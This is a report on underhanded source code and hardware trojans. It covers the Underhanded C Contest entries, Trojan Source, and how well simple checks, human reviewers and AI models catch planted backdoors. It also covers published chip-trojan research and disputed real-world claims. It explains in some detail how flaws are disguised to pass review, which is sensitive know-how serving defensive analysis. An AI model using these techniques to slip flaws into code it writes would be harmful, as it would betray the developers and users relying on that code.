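Most public examples come from programming contests. The earliest contest identified in *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (Wheeler, 2020) was Daniel Horn's in 2004, which asked for programs that seemed to count votes correctly but didn't. It inspired the Underhanded C Contest, which Scott Craver, a professor at Binghamton University, ran from 2005 to 2009 and again from 2013 to 2015.

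### The Underhanded C Contest

Each Underhanded C Contest sets a simple task and asks for a program that appears to do it properly but hides a flaw. The rules in *The 2015 Challenge* (2015) favor short, readable code. A flaw earns more points if it is rarely triggered by accident, the cheating party can easily trigger it, and its author could plausibly deny having intended it. A flaw that relies on mistaking the letter l for the digit 1 counts as much as one that depends on the inner workings of the processor. Contestants explain their flaw in a separate file, so the judges can first read the code without knowing what is wrong with it.

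*Obfuscated* code is different, because it makes no effort to look innocent. An older competition, the Obfuscated C Code Contest, is for programs that are hard to understand, and Craver's rules describe the underhanded contest as in many ways its exact opposite. Wheeler left obfuscated code out of his analysis because reviewers can see at once that they don't understand it and can reject it for that reason alone. A reviewer of underhanded code has no such warning. (Horn called his competition the Obfuscated V Contest, but his scoring favored programs that looked correct.)

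### The warhead detector

Craver set the 2015 challenge with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce the danger from weapons of mass destruction. In its scenario, two countries have agreed to dismantle nuclear warheads, and inspectors want to confirm that each warhead is real before its owner destroys it. Plutonium and other radioactive materials give off gamma rays at characteristic energies. A detector counts the rays in each energy range, or *bin*, and peaks in the resulting *spectrum* identify the material.

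The spectrum also reveals secrets about the weapon's design, so neither country wants to show it to the other's inspectors. The countries agree to let a computer compare it with the spectrum of a reference warhead and display only "yes" or "no". Contestants had to write the function that makes the comparison, which receives the two spectra and a threshold for how similar they must be. The function had to reject spectra that clearly didn't match, but accept a fake in some unusual situation that the country being inspected could arrange.

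The 2015 Underhanded C Contest received more than 40 entries. Its judges gave far more points to flaws that a country could exploit by subtle means (Craver, 2016, *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*).

### How the winning program accepts a fake

The winner was Linus Åkesson, a programmer from Lund, Sweden. In *Faking Fissile Material*, Åkesson (2016) published his 66-line, three-file program with a description that reads like normal documentation and a second document that reveals the trick.

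The method is a standard one. The program smooths each spectrum to remove noise, takes the difference between each bin and the next to get rid of the sloping background, and smooths the result again. It then treats the two lists of numbers, *t* for the test object and *r* for the reference, as vectors and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (*t* · *r*) / (|*t*| |*r*|)

The cosine is 1 if the peaks are in the same places and have the same relative sizes, and close to 0 if the spectra have little in common. The program accepts the object if the cosine reaches the threshold. The cosine doesn't depend on the overall size of the spectrum, so a warhead with a tenth of the plutonium could still score 1. The program therefore also requires the total count to be at least a certain fraction of the reference's total.

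The flaw concerns how much memory a number takes up. C has two common types for numbers with a fractional part, "double", which takes 8 bytes, and "float", which takes 4. Åkesson's program uses a type called "float_t", which one of its three files, a *header* that the others can include, defines as another name for "double". C's standard mathematics library also defines "float_t", but usually as another name for "float". The file with the main function includes Åkesson's header, while the file that computes the cosine includes only the mathematics library.

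A C compiler translates each file separately, so it never sees the two definitions together and reports no conflict. The main function passes on a list of 8-byte numbers, and the cosine function reads it as a list of 4-byte numbers. This has two effects:

1. The cosine function reads the right number of items, but each is half the proper size. It therefore stops halfway through the list and never sees the right half of the spectrum.
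2. It reads each 8-byte number as two separate numbers. The computer stores a number as a sign, an exponent and a series of binary digits that begins on the left. Detector counts are whole numbers, and if they are below about a million, all their digits fit into the first 4 bytes. The second 4 bytes are then empty and count as 0. The first 4 bytes give a wrong number because a "float" has a shorter exponent than a "double", and three bits of the exponent end up among the digits. As Åkesson explains, the result is more or less the eighth root of the true value, so large differences nearly disappear.

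The table shows this for a made-up eight-bin spectrum after smoothing and differencing. A peak now appears as a positive number, where the counts rise, followed by a negative one, where they fall. The reference has a large peak and a small one, both in the left half. In the fake, the large peak is 64 times weaker, and the right half has an unrelated large peak.

| | Reference | Fake |
|---|---|---|
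| What the main function passes on | 512, −512, 64, −64, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 8, −8, 64, −64, 512, −512, 0, 0 |
| What the cosine function reads | 4, 0, −4, 0, 3.25, 0, −3.25, 0 | 2.5, 0, −2.5, 0, 3.25, 0, −3.25, 0 |

(On PC processors each 0 comes before its partner, which does not change the result.)

The true cosine of these two spectra is 0.03, but the program calculates 0.97 and accepts the fake. Both effects contribute, because a function that ignored the right half but read the left half correctly would calculate only 0.25, as the fake's two left-hand peaks have the wrong relative sizes. The large peak on the right does not affect the calculated cosine, but it adds to the total count, so the fake can pass that test too.

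A country could exploit this by leaving some of the real material in the warhead and adding another radioactive substance with a strong peak in the right half. Åkesson generated 1,000 such forgeries, each with 10% real material and 90% of a random substance. Many failed, but a cheating country needs only one recipe that works. One of his examples passes at any threshold up to 0.72, which is above the 0.6 that the documentation recommends.

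The documentation supports that figure with a test in which Åkesson compared 1,000 pairs of spectra from the same material and 1,000 pairs from different materials. A threshold of 0.6 separated the two groups well. Anyone who repeated the test would get the same reassuring result, because two randomly chosen materials seldom have peaks in the same places, even in the left half of the spectrum.

Some ordinary-looking choices in the program protect the trick. For example, the smoothing step averages 16 neighboring bins. Dividing a binary floating-point number by 16 changes only its exponent, so the second 4 bytes stay empty. Dividing by 10 would usually have filled them with digits, and the cosine function would have read noise there.

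Craver praised the entry because a country could exploit it without touching the computer, and because a reader who misses the type confusion would find nothing else suspicious in the code. The flaw is also easy to pass off as an accident, since forgetting to include a file is a common mistake.

### Entries that relied on "not a number"

About a third of the entries used a different trick, which Craver calls NaN poisoning. *NaN*, short for "not a number", is the value a computer stores when a calculation has no defined result, such as 0/0 or the square root of −1. A calculation that uses a NaN usually produces another NaN, so the value spreads through the program. Testing whether a NaN is less than a number always gives false, and so does testing whether it is greater.

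Suppose a detector ends with the rule "if the score is below the threshold, report no match; otherwise report a match". This looks the same as "if the score is at least the threshold, report a match", and for ordinary numbers it is. But a NaN score is neither below the threshold nor at least equal to it, so only the first rule reports a match.

Peter Eastman's entry, for example, subtracts the natural background from each bin and replaces negative results with 0. If a fake gives off no more radiation than the background in any bin, every value becomes 0, the similarity score becomes 0/0, and the program accepts the fake.

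This approach is weak because reviewers can see the dangerous line. C programmers watch for possible division by zero, so Michael Dunphy included a check that sets an error flag if anything goes wrong. But because an "&" is missing, the checking function receives only a copy of the flag, and setting it does not affect the rest of the program.

Other entries produced the NaN in less obvious places. Philipp Klenze's program compares probabilities with a reasonable statistical formula, but its intermediate results become too large to store when a bin has about 1,700 counts or more, which a strong radioactive source could provide. Ghislain Lemaur's program writes a detailed log. A message of exactly the right length overwrites part of a neighboring number, the exponent 2, and makes it slightly larger. The log still displays the exponent as 2.0, but raising a negative number to a non-whole power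 gives NaN. The country can trigger this by changing the owner of the log file, because the message includes the owner's number.

Inspection experts had told the judges that they could not rule out a host country tampering with the computer itself, but the judges still preferred flaws that the measured object alone could trigger. Klenze and Lemaur were among the runners-up, but most NaN entries did not make the short list. The judges thought that these entries assumed too much control over the input, made an unchecked division too obvious, or needed conditions that were too contrived. The flaw in Åkesson's program is a missing line, so the program has no dangerous line of this kind.

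### Two cases outside the contests

The attacker who tried to slip a backdoor into the Linux kernel in 2003 wrote "= 0" where a reader would expect "== 0". The condition "x = 0" sets x to 0 and counts as false, because C treats 0 as false. On Linux, user number 0 is the administrator. A line can therefore appear to check whether the current user is the administrator and report an error if so, when it actually makes the current user the administrator and reports no error.

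gcc can warn about an assignment inside a condition. To avoid the warning, a programmer who intends the assignment has to put an extra pair of parentheses around it, which also alerts reviewers. Wheeler notes that the Linux developers use this check. However, if the assignment comes after an "and" in a longer condition, the grammar of C requires the parentheses anyway, so gcc gives no warning and the parentheses look normal to a reviewer.

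*Trojan Source* (Boucher and Anderson, 2021) describes a way to write source code that compiles differently from how it appears on the screen. Unicode, the standard for representing text in the world's writing systems, includes invisible characters that change the display direction of text, because Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left. An editor rearranges the line on the screen according to these characters, but the compiler processes the text in its order in the file. A security check can therefore look like working code on the screen while the compiler ignores it as part of a comment.

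Wheeler calls this a special case of underhanded code in a mailing-list message that Bressers (2021) quotes. The attack does not fit the contest's idea of a good entry, though, because invisible characters that happen to disable a security check are hard to explain as a typing error. It is also easier to stop, because a simple program can enforce a rule that source files contain only the basic characters of the English keyboard. Wheeler suggested this rule in his 2020 report, more than a year before the attack became public. He also mentioned a looser version that allows other characters in comments, but an invisible character inside a comment can still change how the rest of the line appears.

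### How many flaws simple precautions catch

Wheeler's report, which he wrote at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US government, also measured how well some simple precautions work. He used 40 programs from Horn's vote-counting contest and chose five precautions:

- Run the program with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects when a program reads or writes memory outside the areas it is allowed to use.
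- Restrict C's "#define" command, which replaces one piece of text with another before the program is compiled.
- Ban the letters l and O as names, because they look like the digits 1 and 0.
- Color the comments, and reformat the code so that no instruction can follow a comment on the same line.
- Compile the program with many of gcc's warnings switched on.

| Result | Programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
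| At least one precaution caught the flaw | 30 | 75% |
| gcc should have caught it, but its check for misleading indentation apparently had a bug | 1 | 2.5% |
| Nothing caught it, but Wheeler thought the code would make a reviewer suspicious | 6 | 15% |
| Nothing caught it, and the code did not look suspicious | 3 | 7.5% |

In one of the last three, the code checks whether a vote is "n" or "n" instead of "n" or "N". Wheeler suggests that compilers could warn about repeated conditions.

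These results probably overstate how well the precautions would work against a real attacker. Wheeler acknowledges that he chose the precautions after looking at the programs. He ran only gcc and worked out from the code what the other four would have caught. More importantly, the contestants were trying to fool human readers, and nobody had told them to avoid these five checks. A real attacker could revise the code until it passed them, so Wheeler recommends keeping the details of some checks secret while announcing that they exist.

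The experiment also could not measure the false-alarm rate, because all 40 programs were malicious, but there are signs that the rate would be high. Wheeler found that many of the programs also contained a common, unrelated mistake in how they print numbers. He also cites Les Hatton, who applied MISRA C, a well-known set of rules for safe C programming, to real code and found that the ratio of real problems to false alarms was "unacceptably low". Supporters of MISRA C reply that its purpose is to prevent errors, not to find them, so some false alarms are acceptable. That is reasonable for a small program that controls a warhead detector, but less practical for millions of lines of existing code.

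### How well people and AI models find planted flaws

Wheeler's work also shows how hard underhanded code is for people to review. The contest's website explains the trick in each program, but Wheeler found four cases in which the explanation was wrong or misleading, or the published program did not contain the attack. In one entry, the organizers, who knew the program was malicious, blamed a swap of the letter O and the digit 0. The swap was there, but a misused arithmetic operator some 20 lines further down caused the miscount.

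Wheeler found the flaws easier to spot as he went on. He points out that this may be because the programs were sorted from hardest to easiest, but he thinks reading underhanded code also trains reviewers to recognize it.

Most reviewers have no such training and are not looking for sabotage. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners, and found that most developers do not at first mention security when describing what they focus on in a review. According to the winner announcement for another contest, for misleading JavaScript code, it is easier to skip over code that has a good comment above it.

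Controlled experiments have tested reviewers on ordinary, undisguised security flaws. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues asked developers to find vulnerable code that the researchers had planted in a web application called Anchor CMS. An overview of this and similar studies, published on the technology website HackerNoon, concludes that developers can find certain kinds of flaws, such as those that let an attacker run a script in another user's browser, but that code review is relatively ineffective at finding security problems overall. Reviewers seem unlikely to do better with flaws designed to look harmless.

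AI models can read far more code than people can, and they can also read executables. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra to find them*, planted backdoors in several open-source programs, including a web server and a program that assigns network addresses. They gave AI models the executables and standard tools for analyzing machine instructions, but not the source code. In most tasks, a model had to give the exact location of the function containing the backdoor.

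The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 49% of the tasks, although the researchers had not tried hard to hide the backdoors and thought a skilled person could find them relatively easily. On clean programs, the models reported backdoors or other problems that did not exist 28% of the time.

In one task the researchers had added seven lines that run any command an attacker sends in a network message. Claude Opus 4.6 found the function and the instruction that runs the command, but concluded that this was probably the program's normal way of running scripts and moved on without checking where the command came from. Underhanded code is designed to cause this kind of mistake, but here the researchers had not tried to give the added lines an innocent explanation.

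The results page, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, shows that models with similar detection rates can differ greatly in their false alarms:

| Model | Backdoors found | False alarms on clean programs |
|---|---|---|
| gemini-3.1-pro-preview | 49% | 17% |
| gpt-5.2-codex-xhigh | 46% | 0% |

False alarms matter so much because most programs are clean. Suppose 100 programs out of 100,000 contain a backdoor. A model with the first model's rates would find 49 of them and raise about 17,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 350 would be real. Grabowski and colleagues say that a practical tool would need a false-alarm rate below 0.001%, or about one false alarm in this example.

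The second model's 0% is much more promising, but a small test can't show that its rate is that low. A model that raises no alarms in 30 independent trials on clean programs could still have a true rate as high as about 10%. Confirming a rate below 0.001% would take hundreds of thousands of such trials. Developers have released much stronger models since early 2026, so these detection rates are probably out of date.

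VirusTotal (2025), a service that scans files for malware, reported a better result on false alarms. Its AI analyzer called 164 programs malicious, while traditional antivirus engines flagged 67. VirusTotal's staff checked the disagreements by hand and found that Microsoft's engine had wrongly flagged 30 files, errors that Microsoft later corrected. But VirusTotal was testing its own product. It also used real samples rather than programs with planted flaws, which makes it harder to know how many malicious files both methods missed.

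### What rules and safer languages cannot fix

Wheeler argues that underhanded code can be countered. Its author has to write code that does a particular wrong thing while appearing to do the right thing. This is difficult, and it becomes harder each time a rule removes a trick. Many tricks also depend on mistakes that honest programmers make, so the same rules prevent ordinary bugs.

Åkesson's program shows that a simple rule can expose even a very good trick. AddressSanitizer would find nothing, because the cosine function reads only memory that belongs to the program. But Wheeler's list includes a gcc warning about conversions that may lose precision. It should flag the line that scales the numbers, because that line stores an 8-byte result in what the compiler takes to be a 4-byte number. A reviewer who believed that all the numbers had 8 bytes would then have good reason to investigate.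 Requiring each file to include the header that describes its functions would also have prevented the trick.

A safer programming language can remove a whole group of tricks. Java, for example, does not let a program read an 8-byte number as two 4-byte ones by accident. The designers of Solidity, a language for programs that handle money on the Ethereum blockchain, improved it with the help of an underhanded contest. Many entries in 2017 gave variables the same names as built-in values, such as "now", the current time. The designers had added warnings about this shortly before the contest began, but said afterwards that the solution was incomplete and they were still working on it.

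NaN behaves the same way in Java, so a safer language does not prevent NaN poisoning. Another common trick in the Solidity contest was to send money to a program without running the code that records payments. The designers said this was hard to fix by changing the language.

Some flaws are in a program's design, and checking code against language rules cannot find them. In 2015 Joseph Birr-Pixton won a category of the Underhanded Crypto Contest, which asked for weaknesses in encryption software, with a small change to GnuPG, a widely used encryption program. For one signature method, GnuPG needs a new secret random number for each signature, and anyone who can guess the number can work out the user's private key. If the number is too large, GnuPG replaces only its first 32 bits and tries again. Birr-Pixton's change erases the number from memory after each attempt, which looks like good practice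 because programs should not leave secrets in memory. But after a failed attempt, everything except the 32 new bits is now zero, so the number is easy to guess. Every line does what it appears to do, and a reviewer has to know how GnuPG chooses the number to see the problem. Wheeler concludes that specialists must review code in fields like this.

Even specialists cannot find a flaw in the code if the specification is too loose. The 2015 warhead challenge allowed any formula for comparing the spectra that the programmer could justify. It also told contestants to assume that other materials could not imitate the peaks of a real warhead. But *Uniqueness, Reproducibility and Discrimination of Nuclear Warhead Gamma Signatures* (2024) simulated various fakes, including warheads with lower-grade plutonium, and found that many signatures are not unique and that a country may be able to imitate them.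 Systems that divided the spectrum into only a few bins also had trouble with warheads of different ages. A dishonest programmer could choose a few wide bins, justify them as a way to keep the program simple and protect the weapon's secrets, and write the rest of the code without any tricks.

The choice of threshold leaves similar room for deception. In *Disarmament Hacking 2.0*, Kütt, Göttsche and Gläser describe a working prototype of such a detector, built for about $700. Its statistical test takes only five lines of code, so very little can be hidden there. The test measures the distance between two spectra, and a larger distance means a worse match. They made 50 one-minute measurements each of a valid object and an invalid one, which had a second radioactive source beside it. The average distance was 0.004 for the valid object and 0.016 for the invalid one, with a spread of about 0.003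 for each. A threshold of 0.010 separated them reliably. With a threshold of 0.016, the detector would accept the invalid object about half the time.

A programmer could defend the higher number as a way to avoid rejecting real warheads by mistake. To object, reviewers would need an agreed standard for how many fakes the detector may accept. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wrote in its announcement of Åkesson's win, *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*, that no standards existed for writing or reviewing arms-control software.

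## How a hardware trojan gets into a chip and stays quiet

Diverse double-compiling, reproducible builds and careful reading of source code all rely on the processor doing what its manual specifies. A hardware trojan breaks that assumption for every program that runs on the chip.

Few companies make their own chips. *T-TER* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) put the price of a factory for the most advanced generation at $15–20 billion and counted three companies that could manufacture at the smallest sizes then in use. Most others design a chip and pay a factory, or *foundry*, to make it. They also buy parts of the design, and often hire other firms to draw the layout and package the chip.

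| Stage | What changes hands | Who could alter it | What somebody normally checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design source | Text that describes the circuit, including blocks bought from other firms | The company's engineers, the sellers of the blocks, the makers of the design software | Simulations of the specified behavior |
| Gate list | A list of logic gates and their connections, which software generates from the text | The makers of the software, an outside design house | Whether signals arrive in time |
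| Layout | The drawing for the factory | The same people | Whether the drawing matches the gate list and obeys the factory's rules |
| Manufacture | Finished silicon | Factory staff | Whether the chip has manufacturing defects |
| Packaging | The chip in a housing with pins | The assembly plant | Whether the packaged chip works |
| Delivery | The chip, usually inside a device | Distributors and equipment makers | Often only the supplier's paperwork |

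Most of these checks compare one stage with the stage before it. If a seller hides a trojan in a block of design text, the software translates it into gates that appear in both the gate list and the layout, so the two match. If factory staff add the trojan, they do so after the layout is last compared with the design.

*Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for a German government agency, tries to rank these opportunities. It scores an attacker's effort as κ/τ, where κ is how hard the design is to understand, from 1 for the source text to 5 for a finished device, and τ is 2 in an outside company and 1 in the owner's own. The impact is τ × δ, where δ is 2 for someone with direct access to the design and 1 otherwise.

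An employee of an outside design house who edits the source text scores 0.5 for effort and 4 for impact, the best combination for an attacker. A factory employee who alters the layout scores 1.5 for effort and 4 for impact. An equipment maker who swaps the finished chip for an infected one scores 2.5 for effort and 2 for impact.

These numbers rank judgments and are not measurements. The formula gives the owner's own engineer half the impact of an outsider with the same access, because colleagues might notice. That is a good reason to expect fewer insiders to succeed, but a trojan that gets through does the same damage whoever wrote it.

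The customer at the end of the supply chain can check very little. Waltoft-Olsen, Øverlier and Dyrkolbotn (2025), in *Trojan-Free FPGA Hardware?*, reviewed the published methods for detecting trojans in *FPGAs*, chips whose circuits the customer configures after buying them. They concluded that the methods are infeasible for users, who have to rely on the vendor. A security certificate helps only within its scope and does not guarantee that the hardware is free of trojans.

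### A counter as a trigger

Jain and colleagues describe a simple trojan that consists of an AND gate, a counter and a payload gate. Suppose the AND gate outputs 1 whenever 32 wires in the chip carry a particular 32-bit value. Each match adds 1 to a 16-bit counter. On the 65,536th match the counter overflows, and the payload gate forces another wire to 1.

This takes very little circuitry. Comparing the 32 wires with the value needs 31 two-input AND gates and some inverters. The counter needs 16 *flip-flops*, each of which stores one bit, and about 32 gates to add 1. With the payload gate, the total is under 100 gates plus 16 flip-flops. A complete trojan can be larger. *Designing and implementing malicious hardware*, by King, Tucek and colleagues, reports that IBM researchers simulated one with the area of 406 gates, which used a 16-bit counter to time an attack on an encryption circuit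 and leak its key.

A tester sending random 32-bit values would need about 2^48 of them to set off the example trojan, as many as for one with a 48-bit trigger. An attacker who knows the value can send it the required 65,536 times in less than a millisecond at 100 million values a second.

Manufacturing tests are designed to find defects, such as a broken connection that leaves a wire stuck at 0 or 1, not circuits like this one. For each wire in the original design, software looks for inputs that would produce a wrong output if that wire were stuck. Other tests look for gates that switch too slowly. A chip with an added counter passes because all its original wires work and the software generates no tests for wires outside that design.

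Engineers usually connect a chip's flip-flops into a *scan chain*, which lets the tester load any combination of bits into them. If the counter were in the chain, the tester could fill it with ones without waiting for 65,536 matches. But a factory attacker leaves it out. Jain and colleagues note that including it would make the chip fail its tests, because the counter's flip-flops are not part of the original design.

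When a trojan is in the design source, the software calculates the expected test results from the infected design, so the chip passes even if a test happens to trigger the trojan.

### A processor that accepts a secret password

In work published in 2008, King and colleagues edited the source code of Leon3, an open-source processor of about 1.79 million gates, to make two versions.

The first adds 68 lines of text and 959 gates, or 0.05%. It monitors the data passing through the processor for a chosen sequence of bytes. When the sequence appears, the processor lets ordinary programs access the operating system's memory. The researchers wrote a program that sends the sequence, finds its own entry in the operating system's records, and gives itself administrator privileges.

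The other version adds 117 lines and 1,341 gates, or 0.08%, and lets an attacker load a hidden program into the processor over the network:

1. The attacker sends the computer a network message that it did not ask for.
2. The operating system reads the message to check that it arrived intact, and then discards it.
3. While the operating system is reading, the processor recognizes the trigger in the message and copies the rest into a reserved part of its own fast memory.
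4. The copied program watches for a login attempt with the password "letmein" and makes the password check succeed.
5. After the login, it removes itself.

The result is the same as with Thompson's compiler, but the login program, its executable and the compiler are all clean. Diverse double-compiling would find nothing, because every file corresponds to its source.

The attack was also hard to notice from the computer's speed. In the researchers' benchmarks, an intruder who logged in with the real administrator's password and copied a file slowed the machine by 1.32%, and one who used the backdoor slowed it by 1.34%. Leaving the hidden program on all the time slowed it by 13%, which a user might well have noticed.

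Testing is unlikely to find the trigger because a processor has too many possible states to check. King and colleagues calculate that a processor with ordinary amounts of internal memory has at least 2^655,872. Someone reading the source code would have a much better chance, since the trojan's 117 lines were about 1% of it.

The researchers assumed an attacker who can change the design before manufacture, such as an engineer or the seller of a design block. They ran both versions on an FPGA board with Linux, but did not have a chip made. They tested a third attack, which steals users' passwords, only in a simulator.

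### A2: a counter made from a capacitor

An attacker at the factory has only the chip's layout, which may not have room for a counter of several hundred gates. *A2* (Yang, Hicks et al., 2016) replaces the counter with a *capacitor*, a component that stores electric charge. Each time a chosen wire changes value, some charge flows into the capacitor, and charge constantly leaks out. If the wire changes rarely, the capacitor stays nearly empty, but if it changes often enough, the capacitor's voltage passes a threshold and triggers the payload.

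The circuit uses a small capacitor, which fills up from the power supply and then shares its charge with a larger one. If the supply voltage is *V* and the larger capacitor is at *V₀*, each change of the wire raises it by

ΔV = C_small × (V − V₀) / (C_small + C_large)

Suppose that the small capacitor has one-tenth of the combined capacity and that the threshold is 60% of *V*. Without leakage, the voltage after *n* changes is (1 − 0.9^*n*) × *V*, which passes 60% at the ninth change. If the wire changes so slowly that 7% of *V* leaks away between changes, the voltage never gets much above 37%, however many times the wire changes. This is because the steps get smaller as the voltage rises, and at 30% each step adds only the 7% that will leak away before the next. The trigger therefore resets itself, whereas an ordinary counter keeps its count.

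Yang and colleagues put the trojan into the OR1200, another openly published processor, and had it manufactured. They attached the capacitor to a wire that signals a division by zero. Normal programs seldom divide by zero many times in a row, but an attacker can write a loop that does. The payload is a gate that sets the bit distinguishing ordinary programs from the operating system, which gives the attacker's program full control. The trojan worked in the manufactured chip, and a varied set of ordinary benchmark programs did not trigger it.

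The trojan's designers say it needs as little as one added gate. Trippel and colleagues count two components, the capacitor and a logic gate. Either way, it is much smaller than the trojans in King's processor. It also fits into the gaps that every layout leaves to make room for wires. Typical layouts fill 60–70% of the area, and this one filled 80%. Simulating the chip's logic cannot reveal the trojan, because the simulation treats each wire as 0 or 1 and ignores the charge building up on the capacitor.

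Yang and colleagues assumed that everyone before the factory was honest and that the attacker did not know which tests the customer would run. But they found their trigger wire by running programs on a simulation of the processor's source code. A factory attacker with an unfamiliar commercial design would first have to work out from the layout which wire does what. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a public specification makes this easier.

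### A trojan in a finished layout

The factory has the layout for only a limited time before production starts, so an attacker there must insert the trojan quickly. In *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, Perez and Pagliarini (2021) measured how long the insertion takes. They designed a chip with four encryption circuits, then attacked the finished layout as a factory employee would.

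They used a standard feature of layout software called an engineering change order, which designers use for fixing small bugs late in a project. It leaves the existing gates where they are and fits new ones into the gaps. The attack took 71 minutes of computing:

- 17 minutes to extract the gate list from the drawing,
- 48 minutes to estimate the chip's speed and power use,
- 6 minutes to insert all four trojans.

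The original layout had taken 5 hours and 9 minutes. The 71 minutes do not include the time needed to find the encryption circuit and the wires that carry its key, which Perez and Pagliarini say depends too much on the attacker's skill to estimate.

The trojan never changes an output, so checking the chip's outputs against its specification cannot expose it. When an encryption ends, a small added circuit starts switching rapidly. The switching speed depends on two bits of the key, so the chip draws one of four levels of current. The trojan then moves on to the next two bits. An attacker who measures the current can read a 128-bit key in 64 steps, without the heavy statistical analysis that current measurements usually require.

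The researchers received 25 packaged chips. All of them worked normally, and the researchers could tell the four current levels apart in every one. In the fastest circuit, the steps between levels were only about 60 microamperes instead of the planned 200, because the software had to scatter the trojan's gates across gaps that were too far apart.

This is strong evidence that somebody can insert a working trojan at this stage, but weaker evidence that an attacker could use one to steal keys in the field. The researchers programmed a key whose first eight bits covered all four levels, and read those bits back. They powered only one encryption circuit at a time, and for the measurement they show, they also stopped the clock, which the attacker they assume cannot do. A real attacker would need to get close enough to measure the power of a chip that is also doing other things.

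| | King and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Perez and Pagliarini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Design source | Layout | Layout |
| Size | 959 or 1,341 gates in 1.79 million | One or two components | One to 12 percentage points more of each circuit's area |
| Effect | Full control of the computer | Full control of the computer | Leaks an encryption key |
| What the attacker needs later | To run a program or send a network message | To run a program | To measure the chip's current |
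| Tested on | An FPGA board | Manufactured chips | Manufactured chips |

### Claims about real chips

Sisejkovic and colleagues wrote in January 2023 that nobody had confirmed a hardware trojan outside research. They mention that commentators blamed sabotaged chips when a Syrian radar system failed to warn of an airstrike, but this was speculation. In 2025, Waltoft-Olsen and colleagues still found few publicly known attacks.

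The most publicized claims of hardware trojans differ in what was shown. An undocumented feature is chip behavior that the manual omits, and a flaw is a mistake that weakens the chip's protection. Researchers can demonstrate either on a chip they have bought. To prove sabotage, they also need evidence that somebody added the behavior on purpose and hid it from the people who accepted the chip.

In 2012, Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge University and Christopher Woods reported a backdoor in the ProASIC3, an FPGA with military customers. They had extracted a secret key that unlocked undocumented functions through the chip's test connection, and argued that it could defeat the protection of a customer's design. The manufacturer, Microsemi, replied that it had not designed any way to bypass its customers' security and that the key was for a factory test facility, which it disabled before shipping.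 Some press reports blamed China, but the researchers had not.

This kind of test access is normal. Sisejkovic and colleagues explain that companies often encrypt or destroy the connection after testing because it exposes the chip's internal state. The evidence is consistent with an undocumented feature that remained reachable, which is a possible flaw, but it does not show that anyone added the key without the manufacturer's knowledge.

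In 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported, citing unnamed officials and company insiders, that Chinese agents had planted tiny chips on server circuit boards made for the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached Apple and Amazon. All three companies issued detailed denials. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials from Apple and Amazon, and an outside firm that Supermicro hired found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published more on the subject in 2021.

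If true, this would be sabotage of the board, not of a chip's own circuit. It would also be the easiest of these claims to prove, because somebody could photograph, remove and analyze the extra component, but nobody has publicly presented one.

In 2024, Philippe Teuwen of the French security company Quarkslab studied a card chip from Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics that is compatible with MIFARE Classic, a type of contactless card common in hotels and offices. He found one secret key that works on all cards of that version. Anyone who knows it and has the card for a few minutes can recover the keys the card's owner chose. Teuwen also found an older key that worked on earlier Fudan cards and on some old cards from the European makers NXP and Infineon.

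Other people can confirm that the keys exist by trying them on their own cards. Their purpose is less clear. A manufacturer might want such a key for testing, and its presence in other companies' old cards suggests a shared origin rather than a plot at one factory. For a hotel owner, the effect is the same as a deliberate backdoor's. This is the best documented of these cases. The hidden access was apparently part of the chip's design, so comparing the chip with its layout would not have exposed it.

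In 2025 the Spanish security company Tarlogic announced a backdoor in the ESP32, a cheap wireless chip from the Chinese company Espressif that many household devices contain. Tarlogic had found 29 undocumented commands, some of which can read and change the chip's memory. Espressif replied that they were debugging commands that nobody could send by radio and that only software already controlling the chip could use. Tarlogic then called them a hidden feature rather than a backdoor. Nobody disputes that the commands exist, but by themselves they don't give an outsider access to the chip.

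People have sabotaged products on their way to customers. King and colleagues list several cases, including typewriters bound for the US embassy in Moscow, which Soviet agents intercepted and modified to copy whatever the staff typed. They note that none of these cases involved a malicious circuit in a chip.

### What the shortage of confirmed cases shows

If factory trojans exist, the public might well not know about them. Perez and Pagliarini note that the industry does not normally take finished chips apart layer by layer, which is the inspection most likely to reveal a trojan like theirs. Sisejkovic and colleagues write that a company that found one might keep it secret to protect its business. If 30 trojans were in use and each had a 2% chance of becoming public, the chance that none had become public would be about 55%.

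If each trojan had a 50% chance of being discovered, the chance that three would all stay hidden is 12.5%. So the lack of known cases is evidence mainly against trojans that people would probably have noticed. Attackers make mistakes, and several of the software backdoors were discovered because they crashed programs or slowed them down. If factory trojans were common, some of them should also have malfunctioned and led an engineer to the cause. This is moderate evidence that they are rare, but it is little evidence against a few careful ones in chips that nobody has examined.

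Attackers also have good reasons to choose another method. Waltoft-Olsen and colleagues cite a survey from the attacker's perspective which found that inserting a trojan is possible but takes great expertise and resources. Perez and Pagliarini's 71 minutes are consistent with this because they cover only the computing. The attacker also needs a job in the right factory, enough knowledge of the design, and later some access to the right chip.

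Sisejkovic and colleagues describe a plot against an airplane. It requires an informant at the chip's owner, a dishonest design house, an assembly plant that adds an antenna, and somebody at the aircraft company to install the chip. They think cooperation might make such an attack more likely to succeed than one person working alone. But each additional participant could also expose it. The people who attacked OVHcloud's downloads needed only one stolen account.

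Hardware gives an attacker one advantage, because a customer cannot remove a trojan with a software update. But the trojan also stays in the chip as evidence, so anyone who keeps the chip can examine it years later with better equipment.

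## Inspecting manufactured chips

Two files are easy to compare because a computer can read every bit of both. People can also compare files without exchanging them by using *hashes*, short fingerprints that change completely if one bit of the file changes. A chip's layout is a file and has a hash, but the manufactured chip does not. Andrew Huang, a hardware designer who used to work in the chip business, writes in *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, on his blog bunnie studios, that there is no "hardware hash function" to show that the chip on somebody's desk is the one its developers intended.

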